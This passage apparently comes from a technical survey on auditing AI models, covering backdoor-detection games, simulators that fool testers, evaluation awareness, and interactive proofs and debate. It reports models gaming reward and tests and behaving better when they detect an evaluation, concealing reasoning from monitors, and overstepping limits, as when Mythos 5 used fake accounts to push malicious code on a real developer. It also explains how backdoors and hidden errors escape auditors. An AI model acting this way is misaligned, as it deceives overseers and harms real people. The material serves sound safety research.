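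Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) derived a stronger version from multicalibration in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*. A multicalibrated predictor groups cases by its prediction. Within each group that isn't too small, the real outcomes look to every tester in the class like tosses of a coin with one fixed bias.

Suppose the predictor sorts 1,000 answers into two groups of 500. In the first, 450 answers are right and 50 are wrong. In the second, 350 are right and 150 are wrong. An auditor in the class can barely tell right from wrong inside either group, so she can't do much better than accepting every answer, which gives 200 errors, an error rate of 20%.

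The hard set contains the 50 wrong answers in the first group and 50 of the right ones chosen at random, plus the 150 wrong answers in the second group and 150 of the right ones. That makes 400 answers, or 40% of the total, which is twice the error rate. Half of them are right, but the auditor can hardly tell which ones.

She can't recognise the hard set either. A test that picked out its members in the first group would flag all 50 wrong answers but only 50 of the 450 right ones, so it would also distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

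This version doesn't assume that anything is hard, because every function has such a partition. Each group contributes a hard set twice the size of its minority, so a group in which every answer is right contributes nothing. The original lemma follows because, if the minorities were smaller than δ on average, a simple procedure could err less often than δ by going with the majority in each group.

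The guarantee is weak for rare errors. If testers have an advantage of at most 0.001 within a group and 1% of its answers are wrong, their edge over guessing on the hard set may be as large as about 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The lemma also shows only that the hard set exists for the class as a whole, and a model has no automatic way to find it. Still, a model outside the class may be able to tell which of these answers are wrong, and it could hide errors in this set.

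### A game about planted faults

Someone might also plant a fault on purpose. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can catch one. Their models are functions that output 0 or 1 for each string of n bits, and all of them belong to some class F, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The rules of the game are these:

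1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance selects the trigger x*, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. She gets a full description of the function, and may sample its answers on random inputs. She has to say which case she is in.

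A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable if some method wins almost always, whatever the attacker does.

The defender judges a function together with one input, as a monitor would while the model is in use. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that a defender who has only the model may be unable to detect a backdoor.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to commit to f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could swap the original and backdoored functions, since each is a backdoored version of the other.

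Let F contain the functions that output 1 on exactly one of the 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits, with all strings equally likely. Suppose the attacker may see x* before choosing f and f*. The attacker lets f output 1 only on x*, and f* only on another string chosen at random. The two functions differ on only two of the 2²⁰ strings. In both cases the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, and an input unrelated to that string, so she can only guess which case she is in.

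Under the real rules, the attacker chooses f before the trigger arrives, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on it. The function f* must then output 1 only on the trigger. The defender raises the alarm whenever her input is the function's special string, and she errs in about one game in a million.

### A defender with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number d of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it has dimension 1, because these functions can give either answer at a single point, but none gives 1 at a lower point and 0 at a higher one.

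Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ stands for a constant factor that may vary within fixed limits. She wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and an attacker with ε of about 1/d or more can keep her well short of that.

The defender fails when ε is too large. Suppose the class can produce every pattern of answers on ten equally likely inputs, and f is a random pattern. The attacker flips f's answer on the trigger, which is one of the ten inputs. The result is another random pattern, so the defender learns nothing from it.

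When ε is small, the defender can win by learning. She samples the function she received, uses the samples to predict its output on the given input, and treats a mismatch with the actual output as evidence of a backdoor. She must take few enough samples that they will probably miss the inputs the attacker altered.

With d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, she can use about 20,000 samples for each prediction. The chance that they include an altered input is at most about 20%. If they don't, an optimal method's prediction is wrong with probability at most 10/20,000 = 0.0005. She repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so the runs that include an altered input are unlikely to change the result. The proof then shows that she loses at most about 0.15% of games.

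The idea is that a function with a very rare exception must be unusual for its class. The defender uses the original function's ordinary behaviour to construct a more typical one, then checks whether the two agree.

### A defender with limited time

The optimal prediction method takes exponential time, so an efficient defender needs an efficient learning algorithm instead. Such an algorithm uses random examples to find a function that is very likely to be right on nearly all inputs. If one exists for the class, the same defence runs in polynomial time.

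Defence is sometimes possible without learning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of 2ⁿ functions with completely random answers, which no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that differs from f only rarely, and the defender has nothing to detect. The proof works in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared table of random bits.

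The defence fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can scramble circuits so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with the same size and behaviour a scrambled version came from.

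The attacker chooses as f a scrambled circuit whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored f* gives the same answers except on the trigger, where it gives the opposite one. To show that the defender can't tell f from f*, the proof uses a third circuit, which gives the same answers as f but stores the correct answer to the trigger separately. Scrambling hides this difference from the defender. The stored answer looks random without the key, so the attacker can replace it with its opposite, which produces f*, and no efficient defender will notice.

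A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win this game, because dε is tiny. If circuits in the class have descriptions of a million bits, there are at most 2^1,000,000 of them, so the VC dimension d is at most a million. With inputs of 100 bits, f* differs from f on a fraction ε of about one input in 10³⁰, so dε is at most about 10⁻²⁴. The efficient defender has all the information she needs to win but lacks the computing power to use it.

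The attacker in this proof is also efficient. The defender could have as much computing time as the attacker, or far more, and still lose, because only the attacker has the key. Christiano and colleagues note that the defender could easily detect the trigger if she had the original key. For an auditor in the defender's position, records of how the developer made the model might help more than a faster computer.

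### Decision trees

Decision trees are much better for the defender. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch based on its value, until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in f and a leaf at depth b in f*, then every input that reaches the same two leaves also gets different answers from the two trees. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed ε, so a + b is at least 60, and at least one of the leaves is 30 or more questions deep.

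The deep leaf is almost certainly in f*, because the attacker chose f before the trigger, and a random input reaches a leaf of f at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. So the defender doesn't need any samples. She runs the tree once on the input she is given, counts the questions, and raises the alarm if there are 30 or more.

This defence is faster than any learning algorithm can be, since learning requires looking at many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer. It shows how a model's internals can help an auditor who can't reproduce the model's training.

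They have few other examples, and a simple extension of the idea fails. The extension is to catch a backdoor in a logical formula by looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. An equivalent way of writing the formula exposes the rare condition, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula first. Whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers is an open question.

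Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training but not elsewhere. They point out that the analogy fails for the random trigger, because an AI model's trigger would arise from its design and training data, not from a random draw made after the original function was fixed. They are also wary of defences that learn a cleaner copy, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. The success against decision trees is therefore a reason to look for mechanistic defences, but it doesn't yet provide one for a neural network.

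### When beliefs about hardness fall

Most of these results, whether reassuring or discouraging, assume that some problem is hard, and people have been wrong about such assumptions before. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that the school method of multiplying, which takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers, was the fastest. In 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster one.

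Later methods reduced the number of steps to n log n, which many experts expected to be the limit. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by AI, that takes slightly fewer. Fast multiplication relies on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and the new method saves work by combining many small steps of the transform into large batches. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a further result from November. In the standard model, where each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, the transform of N samples takes about N times the square root of log N steps, and no method can do essentially better. The usual algorithm, from 1965, takes about N log N steps.

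These discoveries don't break any cipher. Cryptography relies on multiplication being easy, since the users of Rabin's system multiply every time they encrypt. Recovering the primes from their product is the hard part. Faster multiplication also speeds up an attacker's calculations, but only a little. For 2,048-bit numbers, log n is 11, so even removing the logarithm would reduce 2¹¹² steps only to between 2¹⁰⁸ and 2¹⁰⁹.

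In practice the new methods save even less. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls the improvement real only in a "VERY theoretical sense". *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains that most of the year's new algorithms are "galactic", meaning they have too much overhead to be faster on any input of practical size.

The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results alarmed some leading cryptographers. On November 30, Anthropic announced that an AI had found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Standards bodies had recommended encryption based on these problems because they expected it to withstand quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the problems "can no longer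 be considered quantumly hard".

The number of steps grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. For n = 256 that would be 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. This comparison leaves out very large constants, and the number of steps also grows exponentially with a second measure of the lattice, its rank. Anthropic said that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two encryption standards but posed no practical threat, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The reductions behind those standards are still correct, so breaking the encryption would still solve a lattice problem, but that problem is less of an obstacle for an attacker with a quantum computer than cryptographers had thought.

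One of the results on Vitalik's list directly affects the theory of auditing. It is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Theorists had often used this conjecture to argue that finding cliques in a network is hard. The theorem that query access lets weak auditors catch every efficient predictor assumes that counting cliques is hard in much the same sense. That assumption may still be true, but the disproof removes one of the main reasons to believe it.

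The evidence for a hardness assumption is mostly that capable people have looked for a fast algorithm and not found one. This is weaker evidence about what a model can do if the model is better than those people at finding algorithms. If an AI company's unreleased model finds such an algorithm, the company knows before anyone else, so an outside auditor could be relying on an assumption that the company already knows is false.

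## When the model is the one telling tests from real use

Evaluators learn about a model mostly by watching what it does in situations they have set up. These tests predict its behaviour in real use only if recognising a test doesn't change how the model behaves. This reverses the roles, so the model is now the distinguisher and the evaluator has to build tests that the model can't tell from real use.

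The definition of advantage carries over. Suppose a judge reads each session and answers "yes" if the model misbehaved. The model and the judge together form a procedure A that receives a session and answers "yes" or "no", so

advantage of A = | Pr[the model misbehaves in use] − Pr[the model misbehaves in tests] |

Suppose no procedure as large as the model and judge combined can tell tests from real use with an advantage above 0.01. Then a model that misbehaves in 0.2% of tests misbehaves in at most 1.2% of real sessions. But this guarantee requires the limit to apply to the model itself, which may be more capable than the evaluator who builds the tests to imitate real use.

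### The regularity lemma

The complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009, is a general result about imitations of this kind. It is named after Szemerédi's regularity lemma, by which any large, dense network can be split into a few parts with random-looking connections between them.

Each case x is a string of n random bits. A target function g gives the probability that the case has label 1, and g may be as hard to compute as you like. A simulator h is a circuit that gives its own probability for each case. A tester A sees x and a label, which comes from either g or h. As Dwork and Tankala (2025) state it in *Supersimulators*, the lemma promises that for every g, every size s and every ε, there is a simulator of size O(s/ε²) such that

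for every A of size at most s, the advantage of A is at most ε

This is outcome indistinguishability for testers who don't see the predictions, and multicalibration is a stronger condition. The repair procedure for multicalibration also proves the lemma. When ε = 0.05, s/ε² is 400s, not counting the constant factor left out of the O notation.

When the model is the one telling tests from real use, the lemma gives an evaluator an imitation of real use only if she can build something hundreds of times larger than the model, so it is of little help to a weak evaluator.

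### Why simulators are normally larger

Three arguments suggest that she can't do much better. One of those in the 2009 paper relies on counting. There are roughly 2 to the power s′ log s′ circuits with s′ gates, far fewer than the number of functions on n bits. If g is random, the chance that any particular circuit predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss is so small that almost certainly none of them does.

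If g were completely random, the testers could not compute it either. Trevisan and his co-authors therefore took g from a family of hash functions, which are random enough for the counting argument to work but simple enough for a circuit of roughly n·s′ gates to compute. A slightly larger tester can compute g(x) and answer "yes" if it matches the label. Real labels always match, while simulated labels match about half the time, so the tester's advantage is about 1/2.

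Another argument from the same paper uses a randomness extractor, a function that turns an unevenly random input into a nearly fair bit, provided that a circuit of limited size produced the input. Let g be an extractor. Because the simulator is a small circuit, g outputs a nearly fair bit on the strings that the simulator labels 1. Under the real labels, g equals 1 on every string labeled 1. Any tester large enough to compute g can therefore distinguish the simulator's labels from the real ones.

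In 2018 Chen, Chung and Liao proved the third result, that a simulator that works by running its testers needs on the order of 1/ε² runs. This limit is similar to the one on multicalibrated predictors built in the usual way.

### Supersimulators

Dwork and Tankala nevertheless showed that a simulator, which they call a supersimulator, can fool testers far larger than itself. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026), which supersedes their earlier paper on this, states that for every target g, every k and every ε, there is a size s and a simulator with at most s gates that fools every tester with up to sᵏ gates, to within ε. If s were 1,000 and k were 100, the testers could have 10³⁰⁰ gates.

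The order of the quantifiers reconciles this with the lower bounds. The counting and extractor arguments rule out this statement:

for every size s and every g, some simulator of size s fools all testers of size s¹⁰⁰

The supersimulator theorem makes a weaker one:

for every g, there is a size s at which some simulator of size s fools all testers of size s¹⁰⁰

The counting argument fixes the simulator's size first, then chooses a g that is just too hard for simulators of that size and just easy enough for somewhat larger testers. In the theorem, g is fixed first, so the simulator can be made large enough that g is no longer too hard for it.

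Suppose, for example, that circuits with n⁵⁰ gates can compute g but smaller ones can't do better than guessing. A simulator with n gates fails, because a tester with n¹⁰⁰ gates can compute g and compare it with the simulator's output. If the simulator has n⁵⁰ gates, it can compute g too, and no tester of any size can fault it. If g is so hard that even circuits with n¹⁰⁰ gates can't do better than guessing, a simulator with n gates can pass by always outputting 1/2.

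The general proof uses the same repair procedure, but the size of the testers grows with the simulator. The procedure starts with h = 1/2 and s = n. If some tester with s¹⁰⁰ gates has an advantage above ε, the procedure adds it to the simulator, which grows to roughly s¹⁰⁰ gates, and that size becomes the new s. As before, there can be at most 1/(4ε²) repairs, which is 25 for ε = 1/10. When the repairs stop, no tester whose size is the hundredth power of the simulator's has an advantage above ε.

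Each repair multiplies the exponent of n by about 100, so 25 repairs give a size of about n to the power 10⁵⁰. Dwork and Tankala state a looser limit, n to the power 10³⁰⁰. Both limits hold for every g, however complex.

The bound from 2018 doesn't apply, because a supersimulator consists of smaller testers from earlier rounds and never runs the larger ones it fools. Dwork and Tankala point out that the result was already implicit in the guarantee against auditors that can read a predictor's code, since those auditors must be larger than the code. A related result appeared earlier, in cryptographic work on how two parties agree on a secret key.

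### From labels to whole tests

Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to study which properties of a function someone can test efficiently from a few samples. Applying supersimulators to tests of AI models is an inference, and a limited one. The theorem shows that a less capable imitator can sometimes fool a more capable observer, but it doesn't give an evaluator a method for building the imitation.

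The sizes alone make the theorem useless as a practical procedure. For n = 100, the stated limit is a number with 2 × 10³⁰⁰ zeros. The smallest size that works may be far below that, but the theorem doesn't identify it. An ε of 1/10 is also very loose, because a model that never misbehaved in tests could still misbehave in 10% of real sessions. Tightening ε to 1/100 allows 2,500 repairs instead of 25, which raises the exponent in the rough count from 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

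A bigger problem is that the lemma doesn't cover simulating the cases themselves. In the lemma, both sources contain the same real cases, and the simulator supplies only a one-bit label. An evaluator who tests a coding agent also has to supply the case, including the codebase, the user's request and perhaps months of messages between colleagues.

A similar theorem couldn't cover every case either. Suppose real requests carry the customer's digital signature. The model can quickly check a signature using the customer's public key, but an evaluator without the private key can't write a new request that passes. A very small program that checks signatures could then tell the evaluator's invented requests from real ones almost perfectly, even if the evaluator had far more computing power than the model.

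The evaluator could still reuse old requests, including their signatures, which makes recorded real cases attractive. She takes a real session, stops it at some point and lets the model under test make the next move. If she needs only that move, she has nothing to simulate. If the test continues after the model runs a command or writes to a colleague, she has to invent the response. This is closer to the lemma's setting, which combines a real case with a simulated answer, although a colleague's reply is much longer than the lemma's one-bit answer.

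A model can still recognise a test that uses recordings. The dates may be old, and another model may have written the earlier steps in a recognisably different style. Recordings of real sessions also rarely contain the situations evaluators most want to see, such as a good opportunity to sabotage safety research. An evaluator who wants to test for sabotage therefore has to add one, and the model may notice the addition.

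### Suspicion without advantage

A model may constantly suspect that it is being tested even if it is bad at recognising tests. Suppose it has a billion real sessions, and one in a million offers a chance to do serious damage, for a total of 1,000 real opportunities. If evaluators also run 10,000 perfect imitations of such sessions, a model that sees an opportunity should assign a probability of 10,000/11,000, or 91%, to being in a test.

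The model would be just as suspicious in the 1,000 real cases, though. Since it can't tell them from tests, it would behave the same way in both, and the tests would predict its behaviour very well. A difference between the two settings would make the tests unreliable, but high suspicion in one doesn't establish a difference.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish testing from deployment and to adapt behaviour accordingly. These two abilities are better treated separately, because a model may recognise tests accurately without behaving any differently. A model may also voice suspicion that it is being tested without being able to recognise tests accurately.

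### What models voice

Most of the published numbers concern models saying they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on December 2. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

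A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it. The 96% is also only the rate in tests, and measuring the model's advantage requires the rate in real use too. The advantage is the difference between the two, so it could be anywhere from zero, if the model raises the question just as often in real sessions, to 0.96, if it never does.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

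The number of comments a model makes about being tested depends partly on how it writes. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6. According to a web summary called *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the difference more to extra refusals and how the model worded them than to a large change in its reasoning.

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was about 6 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reported. Such a model could presumably notice a clumsy test without mentioning it. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to,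 though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Researchers can examine a model's internals for signs that it is considering, without saying so, that it might be in a test. Anthropic found such signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview. This rate, too, was measured only on tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

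### How accurately models recognise tests

Measuring how accurately a model tells tests from real use requires sessions of both kinds. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for sabotage of safety research by having each work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers compared its coding sessions with real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models were near chance at telling the two apart.

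When half the sessions are tests, a distinguisher's accuracy is 1/2 + advantage/2. A model that guessed right 55% of the time would have an advantage of 0.1, and one at 50% would have none. Evaluators therefore hope for a result near chance. Such a result shows that a careful imitation of ordinary coding work can fool strong models.

It is a track record, though, not a guarantee. One attempt measures only the model's accuracy with that prompt, and a better prompt or more examples might raise it. A model could also feign ignorance, as a sandbagging model feigns incompetence. The four models are also older than Mythos 5.2, so the result doesn't show that the same imitation would fool it.

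Evaluators can at least use the comparison to improve their tests. If a model recognises the imitation, they can look for the details that gave it away, change them and compare again. This resembles the repair procedure but is simpler, because the test has to fool only the model being evaluated, whereas the lemma requires a simulator that fools every tester of a given size. Evaluators may have to start again with the next model.

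### Whether models behave differently

Anthropic's measurements for Mythos 5.2 come closest to linking a model's suspicion that it is being tested with its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and the judge could connect this to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

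These figures suggest that suspicion often affects what the model does. But a score between 2 and 5 may mean that the model suspected a test and didn't act on it, so suspicion of any kind could be more common than 43%. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request a little more politely because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that refuses only because it suspects a test.

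An experiment can measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested, with everything else held fixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

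If taking the shortcut counts as a "yes", the advantage is 0.27 for Fable 5.2 and 0.04 for Fable 5.1. Both conditions were tests, and the model was told the answer in one of them, so this isn't quite the advantage that matters. The model may also have taken the added line as a hint to behave well. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

The post's other results suggest how such sensitivity could affect a safety score. On a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary coding task whose scoring happened to have flaws, it exploited them. In peralice's judgment, Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 outside the obvious traps. If that is right, the newer model cheated less on the benchmark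 mainly because it had become better at spotting traps.

Awareness of a monitor can have a similar effect. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

### Mistaking real use for a test

Models make the opposite mistake too. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push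 Malicious Code* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why. They report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

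A model's statement that it is in a simulation may be wrong, and may not even match what the same model says when someone asks. A model that concludes on bad grounds that nothing is real in a test can also do so in real use, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

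Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training improved the models or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

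## Proofs and debates in which a weak judge checks a stronger party

An evaluator who tries to fool a more capable model with an artificial test is at a disadvantage. She is in a better position if the model has to convince her of something. Since the 1980s, theorists have known ways for a weak judge to check claims made by a party with unlimited computing power.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, or a billion for n = 1,000. Suppose someone hands over a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the claim:

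1. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of C and writes the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. She multiplies C by r and rejects the claim unless the two final lists agree.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² steps, so a round takes about 3n², or 3 million for n = 1,000.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's answer C has 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93). Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and she accepts by mistake. The wrong entry affects Cr only when the second coin shows 1, so she catches it half the time.

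The chance of catching the prover is at least as good with more errors. For any wrong entry, switching the coin for its column from 0 to 1 while the other coins stay fixed changes the gap between the two results in that row by exactly the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and all 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. The 20 rounds take about 60 million steps instead of a billion.

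This argument doesn't depend on how the prover produced C, so a vastly more capable prover has no better chance of passing off a wrong product, provided he hands over C before the verifier tosses her coins. Ordinary spot checks are much weaker. If one of the million entries is wrong, recalculating 20 random entries finds it only one time in 50,000.

### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover and an efficient verifier, who may toss coins and finally accepts or rejects a claim. The definition in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) has two conditions, where ε is a very small number:

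completeness: for every true claim, Pr[the verifier accepts the honest prover] ≥ 1 − ε

soundness: for every false claim and every prover, Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ ε

A guarantee against a class of testers holds for every tester in that class, whereas soundness holds for every prover and the tester is one fixed, efficient program. Soundness therefore still holds when the prover is more capable than the tester.

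Completeness requires a prover capable of finding the proof. If a model fails to convince the verifier, the claim may be false, or the model may be unable to prove it.

### Questions with very long answers

Freivalds' verifier could have multiplied the matrices herself, given more time, but interactive proofs can also settle questions far beyond her ability to solve alone. The survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts that Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore check the answer to any problem in PSPACE if a powerful enough prover helps her.

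A small counting problem shows the main idea. Let x and y each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The prover has to say how many of the four combinations make "x and y" true. In arithmetic, "x and y" is x·y, so the correct answer is the sum of x·y over the four combinations, which is 1, but a dishonest prover claims 2.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, written as a straight-line formula in x. The honest answer is x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support his claim, the prover has to send something else, such as 2x.
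2. She replaces x with a random number, say 5. The prover's formula now commits him to the claim that 5·y, summed over y = 0 and y = 1, is 10. It is really 5.
3. She asks for 5·y as a formula in y. The honest answer would expose him, so he sends 10y.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 3, and works out x·y herself. She gets 15 but his formula gives 30, so she rejects.

Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so if the judge picks one of p numbers at random, a false formula passes each round with probability at most 1/p. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to count but only 100 rounds.

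The theorem shows how little work the verifier needs to do, but the honest prover may still have to count all 10³⁰ combinations, which can be far more than any real model could do.

### When only efficient provers are covered

Freivalds' check works because the prover commits to C before the verifier tosses the coins. A prover who wants to publish C with a certificate that anyone can check later, without exchanging messages, commonly uses the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. It calculates the coin tosses from C with a hash function, which scrambles its input into random-looking bits.

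The prover can now experiment in private by changing an entry of C, calculating the new coins and checking whether the wrong matrix passes. With 20 rounds, he should succeed after about a million attempts. With 128 rounds, he needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is out of reach for today's computers but not for a prover with unlimited computing power. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) therefore describes certificates made in this way as heuristics subject to computational hardness.

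Theorists call a system an argument, instead of a proof, if it is sound only against efficient provers. Unlike a proof, which covers every AI model, an argument covers only models that cannot break the cryptography, so an auditor again has to ask which models those are.

Developers of verification systems often accept this limit because arguments take less computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi note in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that short arguments for very long computations are already in wide use. But in 2026, models found weaknesses that cryptographers had missed for years. An auditor who accepts an argument from such a model assumes the model has no efficient attack on the hash function.

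### Debating before a human judge

Most questions about an AI model's work, such as whether every passage of a contract is sound, depend on human judgement. Theorists treat this judgement as a black box, which answers questions but has no formula to inspect. The verifier in the counting example needed a formula because it finished by calculating "x and y" for x = 5 and y = 3. A human judge can assess a contract with or without a clause, but can't say how good the contract is when the clause's presence is given the value 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE fails for computations that can consult a black box.

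In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate a claim while a human judges the result. Their theorem covers all of PSPACE but assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In a later version, doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an unlimited opponent.

Suppose Alice claims that a contract passes a review of T steps, some of which need human judgement. In the simplest version, she writes out every step with its result, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find any error by redoing the review, and if there is none, his accusation fails.

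People often disagree, so another version uses probabilities. At each step that needs judgement, Alice states the probability that a human would say yes. She and Bob then draw the answer with that probability, using a random number from each so that neither controls the draw. Bob can stop the debate to dispute a probability. If he disputes Alice's claim that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

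Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 if Alice is honest, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/5 if Bob is honest. Repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T, where K measures how sensitive the verdict is to those judgements. If the probabilities of the human answers change by at most δ, the probability of the final verdict changes by at most Kδ.

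The number of ratings required can still be very large. For K = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that a person who read the whole argument could judge it correctly.

### Obfuscated arguments

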